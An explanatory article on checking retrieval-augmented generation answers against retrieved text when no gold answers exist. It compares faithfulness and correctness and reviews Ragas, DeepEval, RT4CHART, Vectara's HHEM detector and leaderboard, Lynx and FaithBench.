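# Checking AI answers against retrieved text when no correct answer is available

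## Why retrieved text is used when there is no correct answer to compare with

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up relevant text in a collection of documents and a language model uses it to write an answer. Many customer-service assistants, company knowledge bases and legal research tools work this way. The organisations that run them need to know how often the answers are wrong, but nobody has written down the right answers to most of the questions users ask. Instead, they usually compare each answer with the retrieved text and flag whatever the text does not support. An answer that passes this check is supported by the retrieved text but may still be wrong.

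### How RAG works

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the method under its present name. Later systems differ in detail but keep the same outline:

1. Split the documents into short passages, or chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A neural network turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content.
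2. Retrieve. A second network turned the user's question into a vector, and the system fetched the few chunks whose vectors matched it best (five or ten during training).
3. Generate. A language model took the question and the fetched chunks as its input and produced the answer.

The retrieved context is the set of chunks that reach the model for one question. An operator can update such a system by replacing documents, without retraining the model. The model can also use what it learned in training, called its model memory, because nothing in the design restricts it to the chunks. On the Natural Questions dataset, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages and some from model memory. An answer therefore doesn't necessarily come from a document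 just because the model was given that document.

### Gold answers and live traffic

A gold answer is one that someone has written or verified in advance so that a developer can compare the system's answer with it. Gold answers work well before release. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026), a technical report on testing language-model applications, recommends a "golden set" of 50 to 200 cases, which is small enough to rerun after every change to the system.

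In live traffic, users phrase requests in ways the developers did not expect and ask about things the test set does not cover. The documents also change, which is one reason to use RAG, and a gold answer based on last year's price list becomes wrong when the list changes. For this reason, Commey advises reviewing gold answers periodically.

It is rarely practical to write new correct answers quickly enough. Commey's rough estimates, drawn from earlier studies, are that human evaluation costs $1,000 or more per thousand cases and takes days, while an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to do the grading, costs $10 to $50 and takes a few hours. Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) point out in *ARES* that a full evaluation needs hand labels for the test questions, the passages the system should have found and the responses, all specific to the operator's subject. Their own evaluation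 system, designed to reduce this labour, still needs about 150 labelled examples. Labels added later also don't help a user who has already read the answer.

### The retrieved context as the reference

The retrieved context is the natural substitute for a correct answer because the system has already fetched it for each question and can easily store it with the answer.

Retrieved text is often also the operator's own authoritative source. A retailer's policy pages set out what the retailer has decided, so an assistant that contradicts them is wrong by the retailer's own standard. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026), written by employees of the RAG vendor CustomGPT.ai, describes the implicit contract with buyers as "answer from my documents or say you cannot".

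Checking whether retrieved text supports a claim also takes less work than checking whether the claim is true, which may require searching widely and deciding which sources to believe. If five passages were retrieved, the fact-checker only has to read those five. This job is small enough to automate. In *Ragas*, Es, James and colleagues (2023) automatically score an answer by the share of its claims that the retrieved text supports. They designed the method for settings without reference answers, which they regard as the usual situation for people building a RAG system.

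Checks against retrieved text measure faithfulness, also called groundedness, which is whether the retrieved text supports everything the answer asserts. Correctness is whether the answer is true and answers the question, regardless of what the system retrieved.

### Origins in summarisation and attribution

The idea came from research on automatic summarisation, where every summary has a source document. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) examined 500 BBC articles and five one-sentence summaries of each, four by models and one by the journalist. Three annotators per summary marked any text that the article did not support. The researchers called such text a hallucination, intrinsic if it garbled material in the article and extrinsic if it added material from elsewhere. More than 70% of the summaries contained at least one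 hallucination.

The journalists' own summaries did no better, at 76.9%. These sentences had introduced the articles, and the journalists had included background that the body of the article did not repeat. The researchers presumed that this background was true, but over 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Lack of support was therefore a fair sign that a 2020 summariser's statement was false, but not that a journalist's was.

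Maynez and colleagues also tried an automatic check, a classifier trained to predict whether one text follows from another. Its scores correlated moderately with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness (0.43) and weakly with their judgements of truth (0.26).

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) formally defined what makes a sentence "Attributable to Identified Sources". Given a sentence *s* and passages *P* from a system, *s* is attributable if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to *P*, *s*". In one of their examples, the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" is attributable because the reader can work out his age from the two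 dates, even though the passage does not state it. If the sentence were only "he was 25 years old", the reader would need the surrounding conversation to establish who "he" was and when he was 25 before judging it.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether statements were true. They treated the source as a reference and left its quality to other measures. If the passage had given the wrong year of birth, their test would have accepted a wrong age based on it.

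This history explains why researchers often describe checks against retrieved text as "reference-free". *Deepchecks* (2026), a paper on an evaluation product, uses the phrase for metrics that need no gold answer, including groundedness in the retrieved context. The term is confusing because "reference" here means only a gold answer. The check still uses the retrieved context as a reference, so its verdicts are only as good as that text. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of question answering about AI policy, adopted faithfulness because it needs no ground-truth answers, and then treated the score as a measure of the model's ability "not to hallucinate and be truthful". The score does measure the ability not to hallucinate, if hallucination means making an unsupported claim, but it measures truthfulness only if the retrieved documents are true.

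### Answer, context, question and world

Whether a RAG answer is right depends on three conditions. The retrieved passages must support the answer (faithfulness). They must also concern what the user asked, apply to the user's case and hold enough information for a plausible answer (sufficient context). Finally, the passages must be true.

Es et al. and Saad-Falcon et al. both score faithfulness, whether the retrieved passages are relevant to the question, and whether the answer is relevant to the question. Neither group scores whether the passages are true, which an evaluator can't compute from the question, passages and answer alone.

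Relevance scores can also miss a mismatch between context and question. *Automated Call for Action* (Jurkevicius and Hsu, 2026) describes a system that drafts reports on pollution incidents at two Dutch coke plants and cites the permit conditions that may apply. Both plants' conditions were stored in one collection and used overlapping vocabulary. For 74 incidents, the share of reports that cited a condition belonging to the other plant ranged from 0% to 58.1% across four retrieval set-ups. Yet faithfulness over the whole report stayed between 0.79 and 0.83, and a score for the relevance of the retrieved conditions stayed above 0.93. Faithfulness for the legal sections alone was highest (0.65) in the set-up without wrong-plant citations. But it was higher in the set-up where 58.1% of reports had such citations (0.58) than in one where 29.7% did (0.54), so it would not have reliably signalled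 the problem either.

This invented example shows how faithfulness differs from correctness. An online shop used to give customers 60 days to return goods. On 1 March it cut the limit to 30 days for all purchases and published a new policy page, but nobody removed the old page from the assistant's document collection. In April a customer asks how long they have to return a pair of shoes, and the correct answer is 30 days.

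| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The system retrieves the new policy page. Answer: "30 days." | The system retrieves the old policy page, with its 60-day limit. Answer: "60 days." |
| **Unfaithful** | The system retrieves a page about packing parcels, with no time limit on it. Answer: "30 days", from model memory. | The system retrieves the new policy page. Answer: "90 days." |

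A faithfulness check passes the answers in the top row and flags those in the bottom row, but the customer cares which column an answer is in. A better checker would not help with the out-of-date page, because the answer matches the page exactly and a closer reading would only confirm the 60 days.

Researchers disagree about how to judge answers that are correct but unfaithful to the retrieved text. Commey gives the example of an answer about the side effects of aspirin which adds that the drug helps prevent heart attacks in some patients. The addition is true but absent from the retrieved text. Commey counts it as a critical failure because the user cannot verify it from the sources, and because a model that adds claims from memory will produce falsehoods when its memory is wrong. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking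 the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do not count a true statement as a hallucination, whatever the retrieved text contains.

Unsupported claims are often true, but they may also be wrong more often than other claims. Fadeeva and colleagues labelled 1,782 claims from a small Llama model and found 91.0% true but only 37.3% faithful, so more than half of all the claims were true and unsupported. They had told the model to draw equally on the context and on its own knowledge, which makes that share unusually high. In a small test, do Rosario and colleagues put 18 questions to three commercial systems, including their employer's, three times each, after confirming that the document collection did not contain the answers. The systems answered in 74 of the 162 trials and were right in 45, so 39% of their answers were wrong, compared with only 2% to 3% of all the answers they gave in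 the full test of 1,000 questions.

Whether to flag every statement that the retrieved text doesn't support depends on what the documents are for. A model's memory is not a valid source for a particular shop's returns policy, and an assistant that answers "30 days" because many shops allow that can be right only by luck. On general knowledge, most of the statements that such a strict faithfulness check flags may be true.

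### What faithfulness implies about false claims

Suppose that every claim in an answer follows from the passages it relies on, and that those passages are true. Then every claim is true, because nothing false follows from true premises. So if an answer does contain a false claim, either the answer is unfaithful or it relies on a false passage, or both. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. Hence

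P(some claim false) ≤ P(unfaithful) + P(relies on a false passage)

If 4% of answers are unfaithful and 6% rely on a false passage, at most 10% contain a false claim. This limit holds even if the two kinds of failure are not independent. The real figure may be well below 10%, since some unfaithful answers are true and some answers fail in both ways.

Without the second figure, an operator who knows that 4% of answers are unfaithful cannot rule out that every answer is wrong, which could happen if the whole collection were out of date. Fadeeva and colleagues showed this effect on a smaller scale. They had a language model rewrite half of the retrieved passages with plausible errors, such as altered dates and names, and tested how well various scores separated right answers from wrong ones. On their scale, where zero is no better than chance, a pure faithfulness score reached about 0.21 with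 the original passages and roughly zero with the corrupted ones.

Both figures in the bound are easy to misread:

- They are shares of answers, while many tools report shares of claims. If 4% of claims are unsupported and each answer makes ten claims, as many as 40% of answers could contain an unsupported one.
- The 6% is likewise not the share of pages that are false. One stale page on returns may feed a large part of a shop's traffic. This also makes the figure easier to estimate, because a person who checks the most frequently retrieved pages covers many answers at once.
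- "Follows" and "true" both need a strict reading. The old returns page was true in February, and a permit condition can be true of one plant and irrelevant to another. Each passage has to be true for the date and the case in the question.

The bound takes the worst case and treats every unfaithful answer as containing a falsehood. Fadeeva and colleagues start from an exact version for a single claim:

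P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true if faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true if unfaithful)

They estimate the first factor with a faithfulness model and the two conditional probabilities largely from the language model's confidence in its own words. The combination usually detected false claims better than the other methods they tried. However, its best versions need a modest number of examples labelled by people. Performance levelled off at about 120 examples for short answers and peaked at about 300 for long ones.

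An answer can be true and faithful to the retrieved text but still leave out what the customer needs. "You have 30 days" is true and faithful, but if the policy page also requires the original receipt, a customer who has thrown it away needed to hear that. The same answer doesn't help a customer who asked whether the shop refunds postage. Maynez and colleagues noted that a summariser could pass a check against the source just by copying the document's first sentence, which the document always supports.

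A looser definition of faithfulness makes this worse. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a tool that counts a claim as faithful unless the context contradicts it. Systems with retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while a system with no passages scored 0.978 because there was nothing for its claims to contradict.

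## Ragas: scoring an answer claim by claim

Ragas is an open-source library for scoring RAG systems. Its faithfulness score, which Es and colleagues published in 2023, is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved context supports. *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, from the open-source monitoring platform Langfuse, describes this as the standard formulation, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the same formula.

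### How Ragas computes the score

Es and colleagues wrote two prompts and ran both on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The procedure has three steps:

1. Split the answer. The model receives the question and the answer, and turns each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. Because the prompt includes the question, the model can expand a bare "30 days" into "Customers have 30 days to return a purchase".
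2. Check the statements. The model receives the retrieved context and the list of statements. For each statement it writes a brief explanation and then Yes or No, depending on whether the context supports it.
3. Count. If S is the set of statements and V is the set that received a Yes, the faithfulness score is

F = |V| / |S|

The Ragas library still uses this formula. In an example on the *Faithfulness* page of its current documentation, the context describes Albert Einstein as a German-born physicist, born on 14 March 1879. The answer gives his birthplace as Germany and his birth date as 20 March 1879. Ragas splits the answer into a statement about the country, which passes, and one about the date, which fails, so F is 0.5. Users can replace the general language model that checks the statements with a small trained detector from the company Vectara.

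Ragas also scores answer relevance and context relevance. For answer relevance, a model writes several questions that the answer would fit, and the score is their average similarity to the user's question. For context relevance, a model picks out the sentences in the retrieved context that help answer the question, and the score is the fraction of the context's sentences that it picks.

Whether a text "supports" a statement is partly a matter of judgement. In another example from the documentation, the answer dates the first Super Bowl to 15 January 1967. The retrieved passage gives that date for the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game" and never uses the name Super Bowl. The answer scores 1.0, but only someone who already knows that the two are the same game could connect them. Langfuse warns that judges tend to mark true statements as supported even when the text doesn't support them,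 and advises developers to state explicitly in the prompt that judges must not use outside knowledge. A judge that followed this instruction strictly would reject the Super Bowl answer.

### Errors in splitting

The score depends on how finely the model splits the answer. Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, use a method modelled on Ragas to split the sentence "Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona Spain, 1879" into three statements, about Spain, Barcelona and 1879. If he was born in Germany in 1879 according to the context, the answer scores 1/3. A model that kept "Barcelona, Spain" together would produce two statements and score the same answer 1/2. Scores from two tools, or from two versions of one prompt, are therefore hard to compare.

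Splitting an answer into claims can also remove an error before the check begins. Suppose a shop takes back only unworn shoes, but its assistant tells a customer that worn shoes can be returned within 30 days. If the model shortens this to "Customers can return shoes within 30 days", the policy page supports the statement and the answer passes. If the model leaves a claim out of its list, that claim doesn't affect the score.

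*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent claim-by-claim method, therefore instructs the splitting model to preserve negations, quantities, dates and expressions of certainty. It also keeps the retrieved context out of the splitting prompt so that the context can't influence how the model words the claims. In question answering, the method caught 89% of the responses that contained an unsupported claim when the model split them one sentence at a time, and 83% when the model read the whole response before splitting it. False alarms made up 26.5% of the flagged responses with sentence-by-sentence splitting and 24.5% with whole-response splitting.

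### Equal weights and refusals

Suppose a patient asks how to take a painkiller, and the assistant retrieves the package leaflet. The answer makes five claims: the tablets relieve mild pain, adults should take two at a time, they should swallow them with water, they should wait four hours between doses, and they should keep the tablets below 25°C. The leaflet supports four of these but gives the adult dose as one tablet, so F is 4/5, or 0.8.

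If the assistant adds five trivial claims from the leaflet, such as the manufacturer's name and the number of tablets in the box, F rises to 9/10, or 0.9, even though the patient still reads the wrong dose. An answer that gave the right dose but called the tablets "small", when the leaflet gives no size, would have an F of 0.8, the same as the wrong-dose answer before the extra claims were added.

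A pass mark doesn't solve this. DeepEval is another open-source library that scores answers by their share of acceptable claims. According to its *Faithfulness* page, the default pass mark is 0.5, so the answer with the wrong dose would pass easily. Its strict mode fails any answer that scores below 1. That would catch the wrong dose, but in a tool that requires support for every claim, the same rule would also reject the answer because of the word "small". Someone deciding which answers to correct first would do better to read the list of failed claims, which these tools can produce along with the score.

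A refusal such as "I could not find this in the leaflet" needs a separate rule because it makes no claim about the painkiller, so S is empty and F would be 0/0. Ragas' *Introduction* page warns that such a response may get a score of NaN ("not a number") because a faithfulness score may not be appropriate for it. Langfuse also excludes refusals from the claims, but its sample code scores an answer without claims as 1.0.

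The choice can change an average considerably. Suppose an assistant refuses 40 of 100 questions and averages 0.8 on the other 60:

- If the operator leaves the refusals out, the average is 0.8.
- If each refusal scores 1.0, the average is 0.88, and the operator could raise it further by making the assistant refuse more often.
- If the splitting model mistakes each refusal for a factual claim and the judge finds no support for it, each scores 0 and the average falls to 0.48.

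Langfuse points out that the last of these errors penalises the honest behaviour an operator wants. But leaving out every NaN without inspecting them may discard failed checks along with refusals, because Ragas also returns NaN when it cannot parse the judge's output.

### The WikiEval test

Es and colleagues tested their scores on WikiEval, a small dataset they built. They chose 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, after the reported end of the model's training data. ChatGPT wrote a question for each page and answered it twice, once with the page's introduction and once with no text. Two annotators then chose the answer that was more faithful to the page. They agreed in about 95% of cases and settled the others by discussion.

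The answer that annotators preferred got the higher Ragas score 95% of the time. Es and colleagues also tried two simpler prompts. When they asked ChatGPT to rate each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 10, the preferred answer got the higher rating 72% of the time. When they showed it both answers and asked it to choose, it agreed with the annotators 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. This was good evidence that, for the models of 2023, checking claims separately worked better than asking for an overall verdict.

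However, the two answers in each WikiEval pair were easy to tell apart. Without the page, a model can only guess or be vague about an event that was not in its training data. Ispas and colleagues report that counting how many of an answer's words also appear in the context, without any language model, was enough to choose correctly in 96% of pairs. That count would barely change if an answer copied a sentence from the page but altered one date. The answering model in a live RAG system normally has the context, so a useful check has to find that one wrong date in an otherwise faithful answer, which WikiEval did not test.

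Judging one answer alone, as a live system must, is also harder than choosing the better of two. The word counts for faithful and unfaithful answers overlapped so much that Ispas and colleagues thought it difficult to classify an answer from its own score.

The 95% is harder to interpret because both answers in a pair can receive the same score. With one small Llama model, 11 of the 50 pairs tied, so its accuracy was 94% if ties counted as successes and 72% if they counted as failures. Es and colleagues broke ties at random for the 0-to-10 ratings but did not explain how they handled them for Ragas itself. Ispas and colleagues assumed the published figure was a best case. Because 95% of 50 pairs is 47.5, Es and colleagues may have counted a tie as half a success or averaged several runs.

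### Supported or merely not contradicted

By default, DeepEval passes any claim that does not contradict a fact in the retrieved context. A claim about a subject the context doesn't mention therefore passes in DeepEval but fails in Ragas.

This definition is why answers written without retrieved text scored 0.978 for faithfulness in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The researchers put 250 biomedical questions to GPT-4o mini and used the same model as the judge. Under Ragas' definition, any answer that made a claim should have scored 0, because an empty context can't support anything. The researchers called the 0.978 a measurement artefact and warned against reading faithfulness without other scores. The problem was visible in answer relevance, which was 0.287 without retrieved text and between 0.658 and 0.701 with it.

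The scores for the systems that did retrieve text are also easy to misread. They were about 0.9, which on DeepEval's default definition means only that the judge found a contradiction in about one claim in ten. Any number of the remaining claims may have had no basis in the context. Because the researchers described the metric as whether the context supports every claim, a reader could take 0.9 to mean that about nine claims in ten had support.

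The same thing can happen when the context is merely uninformative. *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, by the developer eyanpen, describes a system that answered a detailed question about mobile network standards after retrieving only table-of-contents entries. The judge classified all 20 of the answer's claims as unrelated to the context, and the answer scored 1.00. DeepEval has an option to count such claims against the answer, which would have lowered the score to 0.00, but it is off by default.

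With the stricter option, the judge sometimes rejected the system's summary of detailed retrieved passages because no passage stated it directly. eyanpen suggests changing the instructions so that the judge accepts reasonable inferences.

DeepEval's documentation is unclear about the difference. Its FAQ describes the metric as rewarding only claims that the context supports, which conflicts with the default calculation described earlier on the same page. The looser default could suit an operator who wants to allow true background information from the model's memory, but it can't show that an answer came from the documents.

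### RT4CHART

RT4CHART, published in March 2026, avoids the ambiguity by giving each claim one of three labels: entailed (the context supports it), contradicted, or baseless (the context contains nothing for or against it). Yu and colleagues illustrate it with four sentences about a subscription service. Only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity. The trial lasts 14 days. Eligible users may request one extension of seven days. An assistant's answer about the trial makes five claims:

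| Claim in the answer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Only new users are eligible |
| Users need no verification | Contradicted | They must verify their identity |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | Entailed | One sentence gives this length |
| Verified new users can extend the trial once, by 7 days | Entailed | This follows from three sentences together |
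| The trial includes priority email support | Baseless | The context does not mention support |

This answer would score 2/5 (0.4) under Ragas' definition and 3/5 (0.6) under DeepEval's default. RT4CHART flags the whole answer if any claim is contradicted or baseless, so adding trivial claims cannot offset an error.

The method has four steps:

1. A language model splits each sentence of the answer into claims that make sense on their own.
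2. The model checks each claim against overlapping chunks of the context, normally 25 sentences long with 10 shared between neighbours. If any chunk contradicts the claim, its provisional label is contradicted. Otherwise, one supporting chunk is enough to make it entailed.
3. The model checks each claim again, this time against the whole context. If a chunk has already supported or contradicted the claim, the prompt points to that chunk as a hint, but the model has to find the evidence afresh. This step can rescue a claim such as the one about the 7-day extension, whose support may be spread over several chunks.
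4. The program reports each claim's label, where the claim appears in the answer, and which sentences of the context support or contradict it.

To measure how well this works, Yu and colleagues needed answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages. RAGTruth is a popular dataset of this kind, but its annotators missed many unsupported passages. When another group relabelled 408 of its answers and published them as RAGTruth++, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Under the old labels, a detector's correct flag on one of the missed passages would have counted as a false alarm.

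Yu and colleagues then relabelled a larger part of the dataset, 2,675 answers, and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. A language model compared the answers with the original labels and disagreed in 1,546 cases, which two of the researchers reviewed. They found unsupported passages in 676 answers that the original annotators had left unmarked. Of the passages they added, 39% were generalisations that went beyond the source and 25% were numerical or logical errors. In one source, an illness had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer gave 100 passengers and 5 crew.

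The researchers checked a random 70 of the other 1,129 answers, found over 98% of the sample correct, and left all 1,129 unchanged. If both the original annotators and the language model had missed an error, it would usually have stayed unmarked.

The table compares how well RT4CHART and two alternatives identified answers with at least one unsupported claim. Precision is the share of flagged answers that were faulty, recall is the share of faulty answers that the detector flagged, and F1 combines the two into one number.

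| Detector | RAGTruth++: precision / recall / F1 | RAGTruth-Enhance: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 0.845 / 0.718 / 0.776 | 0.781 / 0.920 / 0.845 |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 0.808 / 0.983 / 0.887 | 0.663 / 0.992 / 0.795 |
| GPT-4o mini with a single prompt | 0.861 / 0.630 / 0.727 | Not reported |
| Vectara's detector | 1.000 / 0.269 / 0.424 | 0.894 / 0.608 / 0.724 |

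Yu and colleagues emphasise an 83% improvement in F1 on RAGTruth++ over Vectara's detector, the best existing one they tried. They got most of that gain with a single prompt asking GPT-4o mini to mark the unsupported passages, which reached 0.727. RT4CHART's four steps helped much more with locating the errors, scoring 0.404 for how closely the marked text matched the annotators' marks, compared with 0.081 for the single prompt. The check against the whole context raised F1 from 0.740 to 0.776 on RAGTruth++ but made no overall difference on RAGTruth-Enhance.

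The F1 scores on RAGTruth-Enhance look high partly because so many of its answers are faulty. Yu and colleagues report a 1.68-fold increase in faulty answers, with 676 newly marked, which implies that a little over 60% of the dataset now counts as faulty. A detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of about 0.77, higher than Vectara's and close to RT4CHART's with GLM-4.7. An operator whose assistant makes fewer errors can expect a larger share of the same detector's flags to be false alarms.

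RT4CHART also did better against its developers' own labels (RAGTruth-Enhance) than against other people's (RAGTruth++). It found 89% of the faulty question-answering responses and 83% of the faulty summaries in RAGTruth-Enhance, but only 72% of the faulty responses in RAGTruth++, which contains only these two kinds of task. GLM-4.7, a stronger and more expensive model, missed almost no faulty responses in either dataset, but a third of the answers it flagged in RAGTruth-Enhance were false alarms. Checking an answer with GPT-4o mini cost about one US cent.

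The three labels are less reliable than the decision to flag an answer. On RAGTruth-Enhance, RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini correctly labelled only 41% of the answers that contained a contradiction. Yu and colleagues also found that RT4CHART can miss a change in certainty, such as when an answer states a tentative claim from the source as fact. It can wrongly flag faithful answers when the retrieved passages repeat or conflict with one another.

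RT4CHART's F1 scores are far from perfect, so its developers recommend using it to decide which answers people should look at first, not to replace thorough human review where the stakes are high. The method also accepts only the retrieved context as evidence, so it may label a true statement baseless if the context is incomplete. If the retrieved passages consistently support an error, RT4CHART may accept it and attach the false sentence as evidence.

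## Vectara's detector: a trained model as the checker, and how often it errs

Ragas and RT4CHART both prompt a general language model to do the checking. Another approach is to train a model for this task alone. A popular example is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) from Vectara, a company that sells RAG software. Users had downloaded HHEM over 3.5 million times by 2025, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Vectara, the University of Waterloo and two other universities.

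### How HHEM scores an answer

HHEM takes a source and an answer and returns a score between 0 and 1. The higher the score, the more likely the source is to support the answer. Vectara counts any answer that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated.

In an example from Sardana's *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), the source is "I am in the United States", the answer is "I am in California", and HHEM's score is 0.3. The answer could be true, but the source doesn't establish it. If the two texts were swapped, the source would establish the answer, because anyone in California is in the United States.

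In a RAG system, the source is the retrieved context. Sardana got better results by adding the user's question to it.

To train this kind of detector, developers collect sources paired with answers and label each answer as supported or unsupported by its source. The model scores each pair, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that supported answers score closer to 1 and unsupported answers closer to 0. After training on many pairs, the model can score new ones.

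Vectara keeps most details of HHEM's training confidential, but Tamber and colleagues disclose that the open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, was trained partly on RAGTruth, a dataset whose annotators missed many unsupported passages. If a faulty answer is labeled "supported", training on it teaches the detector to accept similar errors.

HHEM-2.1-Open has only 110 million parameters, so it takes much less compute to run than a large language model. It can score a whole answer at once, without splitting it into claims. However, the score comes without an explanation, and a low score for a ten-sentence answer doesn't show which sentence is wrong.

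### Lynx and its altered answers

Lynx, from the company Patronus AI, is a far larger trained detector, with 70 billion parameters in its main version. It reads the question, the context and the answer, writes out its reasoning, and ends with PASS or FAIL. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, made it by training Meta's Llama 3 on 2,400 examples, 600 from each of four existing datasets. Half of the examples had unfaithful answers, which they produced as follows:

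1. They took a question, a passage and the correct answer from a dataset.
2. They asked GPT-4o to change the answer subtly, so that it still looked valid but the passage showed it to be wrong.
3. They told GPT-4o what had changed and asked it to explain why the new answer was unfaithful, without mentioning the change. For unaltered answers, GPT-4o explained why they were faithful.
4. They trained Llama to produce the explanation and the verdict.

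The researchers used the same method for part of HaluBench, their test set of about 15,000 examples. In one example, the passage describes an American football game in which the Kansas City kicker scored from 42 yards and the Rams' kicker from 41. The question asks which team scored the longest field goal, and the altered answer is "Rams". A detector has to find both distances and compare them to detect the error.

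Lynx averaged 87.4% accuracy across the six parts of HaluBench, compared with 86.5% for GPT-4o and 80.1% for Llama 3 without the extra training. The Ragas faithfulness score, with a pass mark of 0.5, was 66.9% accurate. Lynx's advantage over GPT-4o came mainly from three parts whose source datasets also supplied Lynx's training examples. GPT-4o did better on the financial questions and on RAGTruth.

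RAGTruth is the only part of HaluBench whose errors arose when models were asked to answer properly. The training reduced Llama's accuracy on that part from 83.8% to 80.2%. Only 160 of the 900 RAGTruth answers were faulty, so a detector that passed every answer would have scored 82.2%. When Ravi and colleagues added 2,000 RAGTruth examples to the training data, accuracy there rose to 85.8%.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found a much larger difference between deliberate and natural errors. They trained a small Mistral model separately on several datasets and tested it on unseen examples from each. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, whose builders told a language model to write wrong answers. It scored only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on their own dataset, TRIVIA+, both of which contain natural errors. Deliberate errors apparently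 differ from ordinary answers in ways that a trained model can easily detect.

Results on deliberately wrong answers, such as those in HaluEval, are weak evidence of how a detector will perform on live traffic. HaluEval supplies about two thirds of HaluBench's examples. Training also gave little advantage on natural errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a carefully written prompt and no special training, scored 0.617 on RAGTruth and 0.694 on TRIVIA+.

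### The hallucination leaderboard

Vectara also uses HHEM to rank language models. Its public leaderboard, which started in 2023, measures how often each model adds unsupported material when it summarises a text. By 2025 the leading models had bunched together at the top, and in November Vectara introduced a harder test. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give the model a text and ask for a summary. The prompt tells it to use only the information in the text, to draw no inferences, to use no outside knowledge and to keep the summary within 20% of the original length.
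2. Score the summary against the text with a commercial version of HHEM.
3. Report the share of summaries that score below 0.5 as the model's hallucination rate.

The new test has over 7,700 texts, up from 1,000 in the old one, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of a short book. The new texts cover ten subjects, including law, medicine and finance, and about half are technically complex, such as a page from a device's reference manual.

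If a model refuses to summarise a text, Vectara leaves the refusal out of the hallucination rate. It reports separately how many texts each model answered.

When the new leaderboard opened, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model that Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Intelligibberish's blog post *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) lists March 2026 rates of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard* page lists May 2026 as the date of the latest update and HHEM-2.3 as the scoring model.

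One possible reason more capable models did worse is that they infer more. Rashkin and colleagues' test allows inference, but Vectara's prompt forbids it, and HHEM may or may not classify a sound inference as supported.

The detector may also account for some of the differences between texts. Vectara found higher hallucination rates on longer texts, as it had expected. But Chen and colleagues, who did not test HHEM, found that all six of their detectors became less accurate when the context exceeded 5,000 characters. Vectara's longest texts exceed 100,000. The F1 of the trained Mistral model in Chen and colleagues' tests fell from 0.725 on short contexts to 0.504 on long ones.

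The leaderboard is also limited as a guide to choosing a model for a RAG system, because Vectara gives each model a single text to summarize, with no retrieval and no user question to answer. The results don't show how a model handles several passages that disagree, or a passage about the wrong product.

Vectara also sells the detector. Its announcement ends by inviting readers to contact the company about HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations. Outsiders can't reproduce the rates because the texts are private and, as DEV.co warns, the open version of HHEM may perform differently from HHEM-2.3. However, Vectara's researchers have published some of the worst test results for HHEM.

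### FaithBench and the hard cases

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected summaries by ten language models from the original leaderboard for one of these tests, *FaithBench*. They chose source passages for which five detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open, often disagreed about the summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then marked the unsupported material.

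The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty summaries that a detector flags and the share of acceptable ones that it passes. A detector that guesses at random or passes everything scores 50%. In the 2024 version of the test, the best detector reached 58%. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) enlarged the set to 750 summaries and tried more methods. Ragas with GPT-4o did best, at 62.3%, while HHEM-2.1-Open scored 52.0% and a commercial version of HHEM scored 55.3%.

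Most of the errors were hallucinations that the detectors missed. For nine of 13 detectors, missed clear hallucinations made up over 70% of the wrong verdicts. Vectara's detector showed the same tendency when Yu and colleagues tested it on RAGTruth++.

Bao and colleagues deliberately chose summaries on which detectors disagreed, because existing tools already catch obvious hallucinations. When detectors disagree about a summary, some of them must be wrong, so this selection lowers their scores, especially those of the five detectors used to make it. The scores near 50% therefore do not measure how well detectors perform in ordinary use.

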